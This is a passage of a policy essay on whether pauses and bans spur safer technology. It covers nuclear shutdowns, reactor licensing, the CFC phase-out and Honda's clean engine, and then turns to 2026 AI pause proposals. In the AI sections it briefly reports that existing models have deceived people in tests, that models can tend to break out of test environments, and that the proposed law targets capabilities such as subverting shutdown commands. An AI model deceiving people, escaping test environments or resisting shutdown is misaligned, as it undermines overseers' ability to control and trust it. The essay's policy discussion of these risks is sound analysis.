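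Defenders of the closures reply that Germany's emissions fell while its reactors were closing. In *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously*, Morris (2019) reports that wind and solar output grew by 91.8 TWh between 2010 and 2018, while nuclear output fell by 64.6 TWh. Ramana and Delumeau (2020) add that Germany substantially reduced its coal use. Neither fact contradicts the studies, which are about how much further coal use would have fallen if the new wind and solar plants had replaced coal instead of nuclear power.

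Morris has a better argument, that Germany would not have built so many renewables if it had kept its reactors. If so, the ban partly worked by inducing innovation, or at least construction. Jarvis and colleagues allow for this in their second column by assuming that the closures would add 30 TWh of renewable electricity a year by 2020, based on how much Germany raised its official target after Fukushima. Under that assumption, the closures still cost $10.4 billion a year. The closures could have added more renewable electricity than the change in the target, but Germany already guaranteed renewable producers an above-market price, so they had a reason to build with or without the reactors.

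The harm may also have been temporary. Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025), in *Nuclear phase-out*, compared Germany's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels with a weighted average for other European countries that used nuclear power, choosing the weights to match Germany's record before the closures. Germany's emissions were higher than this average for about six years, but the gap then narrowed and was gone by 2023. However, Loiacono and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a lasting effect, using the same method with data to 2019 and a broader measure of emissions.

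Even if the gap closed, the closures could still have done harm in 2023. Germany's emissions had fallen back into line with those of similar countries, but they might have been lower than those countries' emissions if its reactors were still running. Neighbouring countries also burned some fuel to make electricity for Germany, which would raise their emissions and make Germany look better by comparison. And people died from the pollution before any recovery.

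The ban remained popular, with 81% support in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that one reason is that people can easily picture a nuclear accident, but nobody can trace a particular death to the smoke from a particular power station. People could judge a pause on AI in a similar way, because they would notice an accident caused by a new model but might not notice the harm that a delayed model would have prevented.

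### Japan's shutdown and the price of heating

Japan's shutdown was closer to a pause than a ban. By May 2012 every reactor in the country had stopped. Two ran again for about a year, but after that each reactor had to meet stricter safety standards before it could restart. The first restarted under those standards in August 2015. Some owners built higher sea walls and added backup power supplies to qualify, so the pause made some existing plants safer. In the meantime, Japan imported more fossil fuel and electricity became more expensive.

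Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, studied how those prices affected the people who paid them. Some regional power companies had relied on nuclear power more than others, so prices rose by up to 38% in some places and much less in others. Where electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less.

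Their 2019 working paper estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities, which have 28% of Japan's population. At the same rate, the national total would be about 4,600. In a summary of that paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell and colleagues cite an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. They conclude that within four years the higher prices had probably killed more people than the accident itself.

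Multiplying the cities' figure by the population gives only a rough estimate, since people in the countryside may heat their homes differently. The government also asked everyone to save electricity after the earthquake, and the effect of that appeal is hard to separate from the effect of prices. But the estimate counts only deaths from the cold and leaves out any from extra air pollution, so the shutdown may have done more harm than it suggests.

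The comparison with Fukushima is also not quite right, because the shutdown's benefit was the chance of preventing another accident. If the nationwide figure is right, the shutdown would have had to avert more than three accidents as deadly as Fukushima in four years to prevent more deaths than it caused. Japan could also have reduced the harm by subsidising winter heating for people at risk, without restarting any reactors.

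### How one kind of reactor came to dominate

Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. "Light" distinguishes ordinary water from heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Other designs use gas, liquid sodium or molten salt as the coolant.

In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed set to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, explains that light-water reactors came to dominate instead because the US Navy chose them for its submarines and spent heavily on developing them. When electricity companies began to buy reactors, American manufacturers therefore already knew how to build the light-water design.

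Cowan's argument depends on increasing returns, meaning that a technology improves as more people adopt it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first light-water reactor costs 100 and the cost falls by 10% each time the number built doubles. The 16th then costs about 66. If a rival design started at 90 and improved at the same rate, its 16th reactor would cost about 59. But nobody wants to buy the first one at 90 when a light-water reactor costs 66, so builders never get the experience that would make the better design cheaper. This is called lock-in, and it can happen without any law against the rival.

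Britain and France tried for 15 years to establish a gas-cooled design that used graphite to slow the neutrons. The last sale was to Spain in 1967, according to a history by the nuclear analysts Bupp and Derian quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. By the end of 1975, Canada's heavy-water reactor was the only remaining competitor to light-water reactors on the world market.

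Cowan describes the light-water reactor as a technology that experts regarded as inferior. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on it kept engineers from developing a safer reactor, even after severe accidents. That is difficult to prove, because the alternatives never had as much money or operating experience. Lock-in can keep out technologies that would have failed anyway as well as better ones, and some of the alternatives did badly when companies built them. For example, Britain ordered a gas-cooled plant at Dungeness in 1965, and it did not produce electricity until 1983.

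### Getting a licence for a different reactor

Regulators wrote detailed rules for the reactors that companies were building. In the United States, a developer could apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a construction permit and later an operating licence under rules called Part 50, or for a combined licence under Part 52. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes both as largely tailored to large light-water reactors, and the NRC (2026) acknowledges that it developed its requirements mainly for them.

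The developer of a reactor cooled by sodium or molten salt had to do several things that the developer of a conventional plant could mostly skip:

1. Work out which rules applied. The rule on emergency cooling, for example, limits how hot the metal tubes around the fuel may become after a pipe bursts and water escapes. Some molten-salt reactors have no such tubes, because the fuel is dissolved in the salt.
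2. Propose other safety criteria. The NRC's general design criteria were minimum requirements for water-cooled plants but only guidance for other types, so the developer had to adapt them and persuade the NRC's staff to accept the result. The agency did not publish model criteria for other designs until 2018.
3. Ask for exemptions from rules that applied on paper but made little sense for the design. Each request had to show that the exemption was lawful and safe, and that special circumstances justified it, for instance because the reactor achieved the rule's purpose in another way.
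4. Supply new evidence. Decades of experience with light water could not show how sodium or salt would behave in an accident. The developer needed its own experiments, and had to check its computer models against them.
5. Answer the staff's questions while paying for the review by the hour. A design that the staff had never seen would naturally raise more questions.

Any good regulator would require the fourth step under any rules. The other steps were needed partly because the rules required specific technical features instead of the safety those features were meant to provide. Still, the rules did not strictly mandate one design. The exemptions worked somewhat like the equivalency clause described earlier, and the government had licensed a gas-cooled power station in Colorado in the 1970s. The poor fit was also not always the reason an application failed. In 2022 the NRC rejected an application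 from the reactor company Oklo because it had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems.

### NuScale's application

NuScale, an American company, had an easier task because its small reactor uses light water. It planned to put up to 12 reactors in one plant, each producing 50 megawatts of electricity, about a twentieth as much as a typical large reactor. It applied for approval of the design at the end of 2016. NRC staff finished their safety review in August 2020, and the NRC certified the design in January 2023, six years after the application.

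NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour on the application, which was about 12,000 pages long. These figures include engineering and testing, much of which the company would have had to do even without regulation.

Some of the work came from rules written for larger plants. The NRC's criteria required reliable electricity supplies for safety equipment, but NuScale's reactor was designed to shut down and cool itself without electricity, so the company had to justify an exemption. The staffing rules did not cover 12 reactors run from one control room, so NuScale had to show that a smaller team could manage them. A sodium or salt reactor would probably need more special treatment than NuScale's light-water design did.

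NuScale then increased the output of each reactor to 77 megawatts to make the plant more economical, and had to get the new version approved as well. It applied in January 2023 and received approval in May 2025, a much faster review than the first. The staff already knew the design, so some of the time and expense of the first review came from the design being new to them.

### Reactors that cool themselves

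A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. At Fukushima, the operators could not remove that heat because the tsunami had knocked out power to the pumps. Passive safety means relying on effects such as gravity and natural circulation for emergency cooling. In a suitable reactor, water can keep flowing without a pump because hot water rises and cooler water sinks to take its place.

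Some of these reactors use light water. The NRC certified one large design, Westinghouse's AP600, in 1999, and its successor, the AP1000, in 2006. The AP1000 can cool itself for three days without outside power or operator action. The light-water rules therefore allowed some passive designs, but they were a bigger obstacle to those that used other coolants.

Whether halts in construction delayed these reactors is less clear. No AP600 was ever built, and the first AP1000 did not start up until 2018, in China. The United States had no national ban on new reactors in those years, although several states restricted them. Few electricity companies there wanted to order any reactor, and that low demand is enough to explain most of the US delay.

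China halted approvals of new nuclear plants for 19 months, from March 2011 to October 2012, but builders continued with the AP1000s already under construction. When approvals resumed, the government required new projects to meet the latest generation of safety standards, which favoured designs like the AP1000. In this case, the pause probably sped up the move to safer designs, because they were ready and the government made them a condition of approving new plants.

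Germany developed and then gave up a more unusual passive design, a gas-cooled reactor whose fuel sits in balls about the size of a billiard ball and can withstand great heat. It closed its last one in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, because of technical and financial problems as well as public opposition. China was still building reactors, and its engineers used the German work to develop a plant of this type. The plant began commercial operation in December 2023, 34 years after the German closure. In tests that year, engineers switched off the power for cooling and the reactors cooled down naturally.

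Older reactors also stay in service longer when new designs arrive slowly. American companies have extended the licences of many plants from the 1970s and 1980s, which depend on pumps and backup power. A regulator that examines new reactors more strictly than older ones may therefore keep less safe reactors running longer.

### Costs, demand and cheap gas

Electricity companies in the United States ordered 218 nuclear plants, according to *History of Technology Policy*, and later cancelled many of them. Critics often blame the NRC for the collapse of reactor building, and regulation after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 does not fully explain it, because orders had dried up five years earlier, according to Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog. The oil crisis of 1973 had slowed the growth in demand for electricity, and high interest rates made it expensive to borrow for a plant that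 might take a decade to finish.

Construction costs rose partly because new regulations sometimes forced builders to redo finished work. Companies also managed projects badly and kept changing their designs. These causes are hard to separate, because a long project is more likely to face both new rules and higher interest payments.

A later wave of applications gives better evidence because it shows what companies did once they had permission to build. By 2018 the NRC had licensed 14 new large reactors. Companies completed only two, both AP1000s at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. These reactors began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost. Companies abandoned two others in South Carolina during construction and never started the remaining ten. Cheap shale gas had made gas-fired power stations a better investment, and demand for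 electricity was barely growing.

A group of electricity suppliers in the western United States planned to build NuScale's first plant in Idaho, but the expected price of its electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour and too few towns signed up to buy it. They cancelled the plant in November 2023, ten months after the NRC had certified NuScale's original design. Approval alone could not make the plant affordable, but the long review may have contributed to the failure, since faster approval might have let NuScale build before construction prices jumped in 2021 and 2022.

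### A rule for any kind of reactor

In 2019 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write a licensing framework that did not depend on one technology. The NRC affirmed the final version, called Part 53, on 25 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April. Part 53 is closer to a performance standard than the older rules are. A developer uses an analysis of its reactor's risks to show that the design is safe enough, and has more freedom in how to achieve that. According to the NRC's announcement, developers will also be able to complete licensing in stages, and security requirements will vary with the level of danger.

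Part 53 is optional. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) says that Parts 50 and 52 remain in place and that existing technologies can also use the new rule. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* therefore counts three ways to apply. Because the two older ones remain, developers who have already prepared an application under them do not have to start again.

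The NRC had begun approving other kinds of reactor before Part 53 existed. In December 2023 it issued a construction permit for Hermes, a test reactor in Tennessee cooled by molten salt, a little over two years after Kairos Power applied. It approved a larger version in November 2024. In December 2025 its staff completed a favourable safety review of a commercial sodium-cooled plant that TerraPower wants to build in Wyoming. All three applications used Part 50. The older rules fit these designs poorly but did not block them, at least by the 2020s, when the NRC had written more guidance for them. Each reactor also needs an operating licence before it can run.

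American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026) calls Part 53 a critical milestone for next-generation reactors. Its effect will be hard to measure because other changes could also speed up approvals. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the NRC issued the rule during a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, which President Trump had ordered. The same order set an 18-month limit for deciding on new reactors. According to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026), the agency has also proposed letting some developers rely on earlier approvals and tests by the Departments of Energy and War.

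A performance standard also makes the regulator rely more on the developer's analysis. The NRC can judge a new light-water reactor partly by decades of experience with similar ones, but there is almost no such experience with molten-salt reactors. Their developers have to estimate the chance of a serious accident from experiments on individual parts and computer models of the whole plant.

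## Ozone-depleting chemicals: a phase-out that brought substitutes

When Germany and Japan shut down nuclear reactors, coal and gas replaced much of the lost electricity. The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, went much better. Chemical companies developed replacements for most uses within about a decade, and there is good evidence that the restrictions sped up their development.

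CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They came into commercial use in 1928 as a safer alternative to refrigerator fluids that could poison people or catch fire. They were also cheap and very stable, so manufacturers began using them in air conditioners, spray cans and foams, and to clean microchips. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs might destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light, so a thinner one would mean more skin cancer and cataracts.

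### Spray cans first

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Ashford, Ayers and Stone (1985), in *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation*, credit the ban with two inventions. A chemical company that did not make CFCs developed a propellant based on carbon dioxide, and firms outside the chemical industry developed a pump that needed no propellant and cost less than CFCs. But Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, argues that pump sprays and roll-on deodorants were cheap substitutes that took little research. The ban did little to change refrigerators or air conditioners, which still had no good replacement for CFCs.

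Some CFC manufacturers began looking for substitutes in the late 1970s. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a freeze on the remaining uses of CFCs, but industry blocked it, and the next year a president opposed to regulation took office. The manufacturers ended their research around then. They had estimated that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and few customers would pay that while CFCs were still legal.

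The threat of regulation can be enough to make companies start research if they believe it. Ashford and colleagues report that chemical companies began looking for substitutes for PCBs, toxic fluids used in electrical equipment, years before the US ban of 1979. Research into CFC substitutes, however, declined as the threat of regulation faded.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1985 scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. Two years later, after failing to agree on a complete ban, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, in which richer countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. At meetings in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992, governments replaced the 50% cut with a full phase-out and extended the treaty to more chemicals. Production and use of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade.

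People commonly explain this success in two ways. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, said the treaty pushed industry in directions that had seemed impossible two years earlier. Others say the substitutes were already available, so the treaty cost companies little and changed little. This second view fits an influential economic theory that countries sign environmental treaties mainly when the cuts are so cheap that they would have made most of them anyway.

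Chemists already knew that a good substitute needed a structure similar to a CFC's but with less chlorine. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. Patents on compounds in these two families, the HCFCs and HFCs, date back to the 1930s. Two of the compounds were already in production by 1987, HCFC-22 on a large scale and HCFC-142b on a small one.

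But companies could not simply put these compounds into existing products. HCFC-22 was too toxic for many uses, and HCFC-142b behaved too differently from CFCs to work in existing refrigeration equipment. For the more promising compounds, companies still had to find cheap ways to make them in bulk, test their toxicity, and redesign machines and lubricants around them. Companies could make some cuts in CFC use without new chemicals, by recycling CFCs or wasting less. The sceptics are therefore right about the first cuts, but a full phase-out still required a lot of work.

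### Patents before and after the treaty

Dugoua measured how much of that work followed the treaty. She searched 2.6 million US patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for the names of 14 likely substitutes, most of them from a 1988 scientific assessment. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one. The numbers were low and fairly flat until 1987, then rose steeply.

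Research on chemicals in general might have grown in those years, so Dugoua needed a comparison group. She started with industrial chemicals that the United States regulates as hazardous air pollutants, which have similar uses but no connection with ozone, and chose the 28 whose patent or article counts had followed the most similar trend before the treaty. She then compared the changes in the two groups, the method researchers also used to study Italy's ChatGPT block.

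| Method | Extra patents a year, 1988–1992 | Extra articles a year, 1988–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Each substitute compared with 28 other chemicals | 21 per substitute, an increase of almost 400% | 13 per substitute, an increase of over 500% |
| All 14 together, compared with a weighted mix of other chemicals | 84 in total, an increase of about 135% | 49 in total, an increase of about 177% |

The second method is more cautious because the first counts a patent more than once if it names multiple substitutes. Nearly 40% of the patents do. Even by the lower estimate, patenting more than doubled.

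Dugoua also tested whether companies had kept finished substitutes secret until the treaty made them valuable. If so, they should have rushed to patent them in the autumn of 1987, before a competitor could. Instead, monthly patent counts rose gradually. DuPont and Allied, the two most active companies, did apply within weeks for some patents that later became influential, so they probably had a head start on a few technologies. But most of their patents came from 1989 onwards.

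The effect of the Antarctic ozone hole is harder to separate from the treaty's, because scientists confirmed that CFCs caused the hole in March 1988, just as the treaty's effect should have begun to appear. Dugoua looked separately at six substitutes used only in industrial processes that consumers never see, and found that patents rose sharply for almost all of them, so pressure from shoppers is an unlikely explanation. But the hole could still have made companies expect strict national laws, and that expectation could have started some of the research even without a treaty.

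The estimates also reflect the combined effect of the 1987 signing, the later amendments and the national laws that put the treaty into effect, compared with a world in which governments did almost nothing. A patent that mentions a chemical may contribute little to replacing CFCs. The study is good evidence that the restrictions together caused a large increase in research, but it can't show how many years sooner the substitutes reached the market.

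### What made the phase-out work

The treaty listed the chemicals that countries had to give up and let companies choose the replacements. Several other features probably helped, but their effects are hard to separate because they were all part of the same treaty.

One was the schedule, whose first targets were modest enough for industry to think them achievable. Dugoua argues that the research these targets prompted made stricter ones affordable. In an invented example, governments will accept a cost of up to $5 for each tonne of CFCs avoided. The first half would cost $2 a tonne to avoid and the rest $12, so governments agree to cut half. If the research that follows lowers the cost of the rest to $4 a tonne, governments can agree to cut that too. Something similar happened between 1987 and 1992, which counts against the theory that treaties only achieve what is already cheap.

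Exemptions for essential uses let countries phase out other uses of CFCs without waiting for substitutes in the hardest cases. The main exemption was for asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to deliver the drug. Patients could keep using them while drug companies developed new versions. The most cited patent in Dugoua's data is for an inhaler that uses HFC-134a instead.

The treaty also reduced leakage. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and threatened to ban imports of goods made with CFCs from those countries. A country that stayed out to make cheap refrigerators with CFCs could therefore lose its export markets. Poorer countries had more time to comply, and in 1990 richer countries agreed to pay into a fund to cover the poorer countries' extra costs. China and India joined only after that agreement. Every country has now ratified the treaty.

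Finally, the largest producers could sell the replacements. DuPont made about half of the CFCs sold in the United States, but CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, so it could survive losing them. It had the chemists and factories to make substitutes, and the treaty bound its competitors too. Companies with many CFC patents generally also had many patents on substitutes, though firms that had never patented a substitute before the treaty obtained 43% of the later patents.

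### Substitutes that warm the climate

Some of the substitutes were also harmful. HCFCs still contain chlorine and do some damage to ozone, so governments later added them to the phase-out. HFCs contain no chlorine, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and the treaty originally restricted chemicals only for their effect on ozone. In 2016 governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment, which took effect in 2019 and gradually reduces the use of HFCs.

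This flaw doesn't make the original phase-out a mistake, because CFCs are greenhouse gases too, and most of them warm the climate more, kilogram for kilogram, than the HFCs that replaced them. But companies spent years redesigning equipment around HFCs and then had to start again. If the treaty had also limited warming from the beginning, some of the research might have gone into chemicals that harmed neither ozone nor the climate, though the added limit might also have made the first agreement harder to reach.

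### Honda's engine without a catalytic converter

Economists call a rule technology-forcing if it sets a standard that existing technology cannot meet (Gerard and Lave, 2007, *Experiments in technology forcing*). Ashford and colleagues reviewed ten American rules on toxic substances and concluded that strictness matters most. A mild 1972 limit on asbestos dust, for example, led factories to install hoods and vacuum systems instead of replacing the asbestos. Ashford and colleagues also warn that detailed specifications spread the best existing technology quickly but may discourage anything new. They acknowledge that their classification of the cases is partly subjective.

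Equitable Growth (2016) considers the US Clean Air Act of 1970 probably the best-known American example. The Act required 1975-model cars to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than 1970 cars. Honda's *The CVCC Engine* says that carmakers around the world called the limits unattainable. Most were relying on the catalytic converter, which destroys pollutants in the exhaust pipe.

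Honda had experimented with devices of this kind but doubted that they would keep working in everyday use. It changed the engine instead, as Abernathy and Ronan (1980) describe in *Honda Motor Company's CVCC Engine*. A small extra chamber around each cylinder's spark plug received a fuel-rich mixture that was easy to light. The flame then spread to a much thinner mixture in the main cylinder, which burned slowly and more completely. The peak temperature was lower, which also reduced nitrogen oxides. The engine met the 1975 limits without a converter and used little fuel.

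The Act alone did not produce this engine. Honda started work in 1968, when California already had exhaust limits, and the basic idea was about 50 years old. But Honda was a small carmaker that needed an advantage over Toyota and Nissan, and strict limits created a market for a clean engine. Tests by the EPA, Honda and others showed that the design could work in American manufacturers' large V8 engines, although those manufacturers had said it would not.

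The EPA still had to postpone the limits. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reprints the ruling by the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus. He found that engines like Honda's could meet the 1975 limits, but that the industry could not switch to them in time to supply more than a fraction of the market. Conventional engines generally needed catalytic converters, and he feared that fitting them to ten million cars at once could stop production lines. He therefore gave the industry another year and set easier interim limits, which were stricter in California than elsewhere.

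| Grams per mile | Unburned fuel | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with no controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Original limits for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Revised national limits for 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Revised California limits for 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

Ruckelshaus chose the California limits so that manufacturers would have to fit converters to conventional cars there and learn to mass-produce them. But he wrote the rule in grams per mile, so Honda could sell cars without converters. If he had required converters, Honda's buyers would have paid for equipment their cars didn't need and for the unleaded petrol that converters require. Honda would have lost much of its reward for developing the engine, and regulators would have missed the chance to see how a different design performed on the road.

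Converters improved, limits on nitrogen oxides later became stricter, and Honda adopted converters too. Requiring Honda's engine would also have been a mistake, because it would have shut out the technology that proved better in the long run. Even with a performance standard, regulators have to decide how strict the limit is and when it applies. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* notes that companies missed standards under the Act, officials postponed deadlines and court disputes delayed enforcement. Regulators also depended on the industry for information about what was possible. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* adds that this information was scarce because a legal settlement barred American carmakers from sharing their emissions research.

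### What AI has and lacks

AI resembles the CFC industry in that a few large companies build the most capable models and would be well placed to develop safer ones. Lawmakers could copy the treaty's gradual schedule and its exemptions, for example by tightening safety requirements over several years and allowing safety research throughout. They could also pressure countries that stay outside an agreement by limiting their access to advanced chips, much as the Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions.

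CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, however, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their frontier models. So the AI companies would have good reason to accept a rule that let them sell a safer version, and to fight one that left them with nothing comparable to sell. Trade pressure may also be weaker, because a country outside the agreement could benefit from using its own models at home even if nobody abroad bought them. Inspectors would find it harder to check what a data centre is doing than to count tonnes of a chemical.

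AI also lacks an equally clear set of candidate substitutes. In 1987 chemists could list the compounds worth testing. AI developers can list security measures in a similar way, which is why OpenAI could tighten security at its laboratory within weeks in 2026. But they have no such list of methods for controlling a model much more capable than people. A restriction would still give them a reason to search for these methods, but nobody knows whether the search would take two years or 20.

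The most serious difference is that AI's danger is harder to measure. Officials could measure CFCs in tonnes and exhaust in grams per mile, and both figures were closely related to the harm. The easiest thing to measure in AI is the number of operations used in training, which is a much poorer guide to danger. A limit on operations would encourage companies to get the same abilities from less computing power, as US chip controls may already have done in China. Companies could then legally build a model just as dangerous as the one the rule was meant to stop.

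## Pauses now proposed in law and by treaty

### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the open letter that made the overhang argument prominent. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers. They wanted all major developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, in a way outsiders could verify. If the companies did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the halt, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and researchers would try to make existing models more reliable and easier to understand.

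No major laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but by May Google was training its Gemini model. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. A company that stopped alone risked falling behind, and no government had a law or an agency ready to make every company stop.

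Governments asked for testing and information instead. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House they would test models before release. In October President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the European Union placed extra duties on makers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. All of these measures allowed developers to keep training larger models.

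In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would have had little use for the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument is reasonable for alignment research, but writing shared protocols did not require powerful models. When the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 in 2026, companies and officials still had no common scale for judging a failed safeguard. They might have written one during a pause in 2023, though they could also have written it without a pause.

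### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders introduced S. 5493 in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. The bills combine a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on a much larger group of advanced systems.

The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that either exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill would ban building, deploying, acquiring or distributing such a system.

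Both definitions would be hard to apply. Models could come to meet the first gradually, and Amodei already writes that AI is "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". Nobody can safely test whether a model meets the second, so officials would have to infer it from lesser abilities. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes self-modification as only a warning sign for officials. The difference matters because existing models have already deceived people in tests, so a strict ban on that ability could remove products that the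 pause would leave on sale.

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about twice that many in 2023. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each took less than half the threshold, yet both were more capable than GPT-4. Developers could therefore keep building quite powerful models during the pause, and would have a strong incentive to get more capability from each operation. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year, but better training methods could appear between adjustments.

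Tom's Guide reports that company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Other people could face a ten-year ban from the industry, according to The Standard. Companies could lose their permission to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets. The sponsors say the prison terms are similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. With penalties this severe, a company's lawyers might stop any experiment whose legality is unclear, including safety experiments that Congress did not mean to forbid.

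### A developer's first day

The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy unreleased ones. Neither the sponsors' press release nor the reports in The Standard, Tom's Guide and Roll Call mention an exemption for safety research or for repairs to models already on sale.

| What the company has | What it could probably still do | What it probably could not do |
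|---|---|---|
| A covered model on sale | Keep selling it, add outside filters, monitor its use, or withdraw it | Retrain it to behave more safely |
| A finished model awaiting release | Test it and study its internal workings | Release or fine-tune it |
| A covered model halfway through training | Store the unfinished model | Finish training it |
| A team of safety researchers | Observe covered models, and train or alter smaller ones | Alter a covered model to see how its behaviour changes |
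| Spare chips | Serve more customers, or train smaller models | Train another covered model |

If somebody found a way to get dangerous hacking help from the model on sale that afternoon, the company could not train the model to refuse. It could restrict access or withdraw the product. It could also screen requests with a new classifier, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5, because the classifier would be a separate and much smaller AI system. Even the classifier might be illegal if the law treated the model and its filters as one system.

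Filters would do less about faults in the model's own behaviour, such as a tendency to break out of test environments. OpenAI credited Astra's better behaviour partly to changes in pretraining, which the pause would forbid for a model of that size. Researchers could still test similar changes on smaller models but could not confirm that the changes worked on the largest ones.

The sponsors do expect dangerous models to be repaired. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Sanders' office, the new department would supervise the removal of capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Tom's Guide adds that the department could order a company to modify a system, disconnect it from the internet or make it inoperative. However, the department would not yet exist on the first day. Congress could fix this by letting companies make urgent repairs and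 report them to an existing agency until the department opened.

The table also suggests that much of the freed computing power would go to serving customers. A pause used that way would do little for safety if, as in Gan's model, safety comes mainly from research.

### When the pause would end

The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. In 2019, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to write a licensing framework for any kind of reactor. The agency already had expert staff but did not finish until 2026. Rules for AI could be simpler, but a new department would also have to recruit people AI companies pay very well.

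A president could legally prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing permissive rules.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model. Licensing would probably encourage safer designs more than the pause would, because a company could earn the right to sell a model by making it safer. But the department would need a convincing way to judge safety, which the reports don't describe.

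The reported terms do not stop companies from buying chips during the pause, so they do little about overhang. An earlier bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would have addressed it more directly by barring companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law.

Some employees of AI companies support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who says that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Roll Call reports that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill's sponsors but preferred a more measured approach.

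Casar acknowledged that others, including people in the industry, oppose a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such agreements and export controls aims of US policy, but the pause would not depend on reaching an agreement. Chinese models are about four months behind on Epoch AI's general index, so the United States could lose its lead during a pause of several years before other countries had agreed to anything.

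### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he thinks it can be built safely. His November essay outlines a law that would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and require developers to pace their work at the frontier.

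Embedded evaluators are outsiders with nearly the same access as employees. Amodei compares them to government supervisors who work inside banks. They would examine a company's training process as well as its finished models, so they could check whether it had kept a promise to slow down. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. Companies would need this confirmation before each advance in capability, which makes pacing closer to the continuing restraint that Carlsmith prefers than to a single halt.

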